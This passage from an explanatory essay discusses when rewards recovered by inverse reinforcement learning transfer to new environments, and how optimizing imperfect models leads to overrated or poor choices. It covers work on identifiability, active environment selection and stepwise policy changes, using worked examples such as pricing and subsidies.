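A researcher who watches the driver on both maps can tell which explanation is right. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) extends this idea to a researcher who can design the environments. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x, but it might also value square y, which lies on some of those paths. When the researcher moves the walls, the agent's behavior shows that it does value y. Its behavior in a further maze shows that it prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

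If the researcher can make any action lead anywhere, a few environments are enough to estimate how much the agent values each place. The researcher first finds the best and worst places by offering direct choices between pairs. They then offer a choice between staying in some other place and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. The researcher can test many places at once in each environment, and each environment halves the remaining uncertainty. For 100 places, about 20 environments would determine every value to within 1 percent of the range.

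This procedure assumes an agent that never makes mistakes and whose reward depends only on its location. In simulated mazes with 100 squares and a top reward of 10, the best estimate from a single maze was still wrong by more than 5 points on at least one square.

Cao and colleagues show that if people choose with logit randomness, their behavior in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, and so does their behavior under two different weights on the future. In the second case, the driver enjoys a pleasant road immediately but a pleasant town only later, so a less patient driver would take the coast road less often if the town were the attraction, but just as often if it were the road. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result on environments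 and note that a researcher can then find the best behavior in any other environment with the same reward.

These results require exact knowledge of the choice probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly a recovered reward can transfer without it. In their example, an agent moves between a good state and a bad one. Its actions have no effect on where it goes next in one environment and a very small effect in another. It therefore acts almost at random in both, and a reward with the sign reversed fits nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, an agent optimizing the reversed reward would tend to leave.

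Their remedy is to measure how different the environments are. In a simple picture, the rewards that fit behavior in one environment lie along a line, those that fit in another lie along a second line, and the true reward is where they cross. If the researcher knows each line only to within a distance e, and the lines cross at an angle θ, the estimated reward can be wrong by up to

e / sin(θ / 2)

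This is 1.4 times e at 90 degrees and 57 times e at 2 degrees. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this to prove that a reward which nearly fits behavior in two sufficiently different environments will lose little in any other. They also prove that a reward estimated in a single environment transfers to nearby ones, which supports using a model for modest changes.

The guarantees are very loose, however. With rewards between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.9 on the future and ordinary logit randomness, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The bound describes the worst case, and their simulations on a windy grid were more encouraging. Rewards learned from one agent in a north wind and another in an east wind transferred better to a south wind when the winds were stronger, because stronger winds made the two environments more different.

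All these results assume policy invariance, so they can't be evidence for it. If paying mothers changes how much weight a household gives to food, as may have happened in Mexico, watching it under both policies won't reveal one reward that explains its behavior in both cases.

The researcher must also know what options people have and where their actions lead. Tran and colleagues describe a commuter who avoids a tolled road. This could reflect dislike of the toll, a school deadline, lack of a car, ignorance of the route, congestion or a gap in the GPS record. A flexible reward can fit the behavior well whatever the cause, but only until one of these factors changes.

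### Why a small average error can lead to a bad choice

Even if the reward were unique, the researcher would have to estimate it, and optimizing an estimate that contains errors can lead to poor choices. Fluri and colleagues proved that a low average error on the training data does not guarantee low regret, which is the value of the best available option minus the value of the one chosen.

Suppose options have true values between 0 and 10, and the model scores all of them exactly, except for one kind that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the options in the data. Its true value is 0, but the model gives it 11. The average error is only 0.011 points, and 82 percent of random holdout samples of 200 options would contain no errors. But someone who picks the option with the highest score will always pick this kind, and their regret will be 10, the largest possible.

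The average error does limit how wrong the model can be about common options. If e is the average size of the error and p(i) is the share of the data made up of option i, then

error for option i ≤ e / p(i)

In this example, the error on an option that makes up a tenth of the data can be at most 0.11 points. The error has no limit for an option that never appears in the data, such as a policy far from the tested conditions.

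### How the search picks out overrated options

Smaller and more common mistakes can also cause trouble. The firm choosing among ten equally good prices overestimated its earnings by about 1.5 standard deviations of the model's errors. With 100 equally good policies and the same independent, normally distributed errors, the model will overrate its top choice by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and with 10,000 by about 3.9. Searching more policies therefore makes the forecast more exaggerated, though it does no other harm here because the policies are equally good.

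Errors are usually larger far from the data, so choosing the policy with the best predicted outcome tends to favor distant policies, even when they are worse. Suppose a researcher compares 100 policies close to tested conditions, whose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, with 100 distant ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 5. The distant policies are truly worse by 5 points. The best-looking policy close to the data will be overrated by about 2.5 points and the best-looking distant one by about 12.5, so the distant one will usually look better despite being 5 points worse.

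Successful predictions at tested conditions do little to prevent this, because errors there are smaller than errors far from those conditions. The errors may also not be independent. If a model understates everyone's sensitivity to price, it will overrate every high price, and averaging over many policies won't reveal the mistake.

### Whether the right mechanism is enough

Supporters of structural models can reply that these models are meant for extrapolation. A researcher who knows that the driver likes the harbor town can predict the driver's route on any map, even one unlike any the driver has seen. Keane and Wolpin's forecasts for Texas, where welfare benefits were much lower than in the states they used for estimation, somewhat support this reply.

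A model with the right mechanism can predict behavior far from the tested conditions, but a test close to the data may not show that a model has the right mechanism. Suppose half of a group would attend a course without a subsidy. In one model, a subsidy of b dollars multiplies the odds of attending by exp(0.01b), and in another it multiplies them by 1 + 0.01b. Both models predict about 52% attendance with a $10 subsidy, but with a $500 subsidy the first predicts 99% and the second 86%.

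| Subsidy | First model, % attending | Second model, % attending |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| $200 | 88 | 75 |

To tell these models apart reliably, a researcher would need to offer the subsidy to roughly 700,000 people at $10, but only about 100 at $200. If the first model passes a test at $10, the result is evidence about small subsidies but provides almost no evidence about which mechanism is right.

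### Choosing tests for what they reveal

This is a strong argument for making tests deliberately distant, and machine learning researchers have recently begun to work out which tests to choose. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. They prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks as the researcher collects more demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behavior in any of the tested ones, so more data from those environments can't reduce it.

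They tested the method on simulated agents with 20 possible situations and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations, from either one environment or a set of ten. The table gives the worst loss across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly varied" sets, the environments all differed from one another by about the same amount.

| What the learner did | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
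|---|---|---|
| Copied behavior from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Learned a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Learned a reward from all ten in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learned a reward from chosen environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |

Learning a reward from a single environment did worse than copying behavior, even though the usual reason for learning rewards is that they transfer better. In the evenly varied sets, the variety of environments accounted for most of the difference. Choosing environments carefully mattered more when some were nearly redundant.

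The most informative environments were sometimes unrealistic. In a set of mazes, the method often chose ones where the agent could not reach any goal. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that it valued all ordinary squares equally.

These agents followed the assumed choice rule exactly, with a known amount of randomness, and their rewards were the same everywhere. The same can't be assumed of people, and few governments can choose their environments so freely. It is still useful to test the differences that the intended policy depends on. Before rerouting roads, for example, a city would learn more from a short closure that cuts a popular road off from its usual destination than from another year of ordinary traffic.

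Researchers who can't vary the environment can still avoid relying on one arbitrary reward. Villin and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 by Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli, who choose rewards that are robust across the range consistent with the data. Villin and colleagues also cite a 2026 guarantee by Hao and colleagues for moving from one environment to a particular new one. The guarantee requires data covering the situations people would reach in the new environment, so it doesn't apply to the most distant changes.

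### Limiting the search and moving in steps

Another response is to optimize less. If the chosen policy never makes any option more than k times as common as it was in the data, the average error under that policy is at most k times the average error in the data. Best-of-n sampling from a language model meets this condition with k = n, provided the error was measured on answers from the same model. With the average error of 0.011 from the earlier example, the best of 16 answers could be overrated by at most 0.18 points on average. For the best of 1,000, the limit is 11 points, which is too loose to be useful.

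Limits of this kind also exclude good options that were rare in the data. A researcher can relax them in steps by making a modest change, checking the prediction, re-estimating the model on the new behavior and then repeating the process. Each step relies only on transfer to nearby conditions and adds an environment to learn from. Collecting new rounds of human comparisons plays a similar role in training language models, where it delayed overoptimization but didn't eliminate it.

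ZipRecruiter could have gone from its highest tested price, $399, to the recommended $6,292 in about 13 increases of 25 percent. It would probably have stopped long before reaching $6,292, when customers stopped buying. Stepwise testing works well here because prices are easy to change and purchases are quick to observe.

Making a change in small steps works less well when harm takes years to appear, since a firm could take several steps before losing the customers it annoyed with the first. A city can raise a fare by 5 percent and watch what happens before raising it further, but some changes, such as closing a bridge, can't be made in steps.
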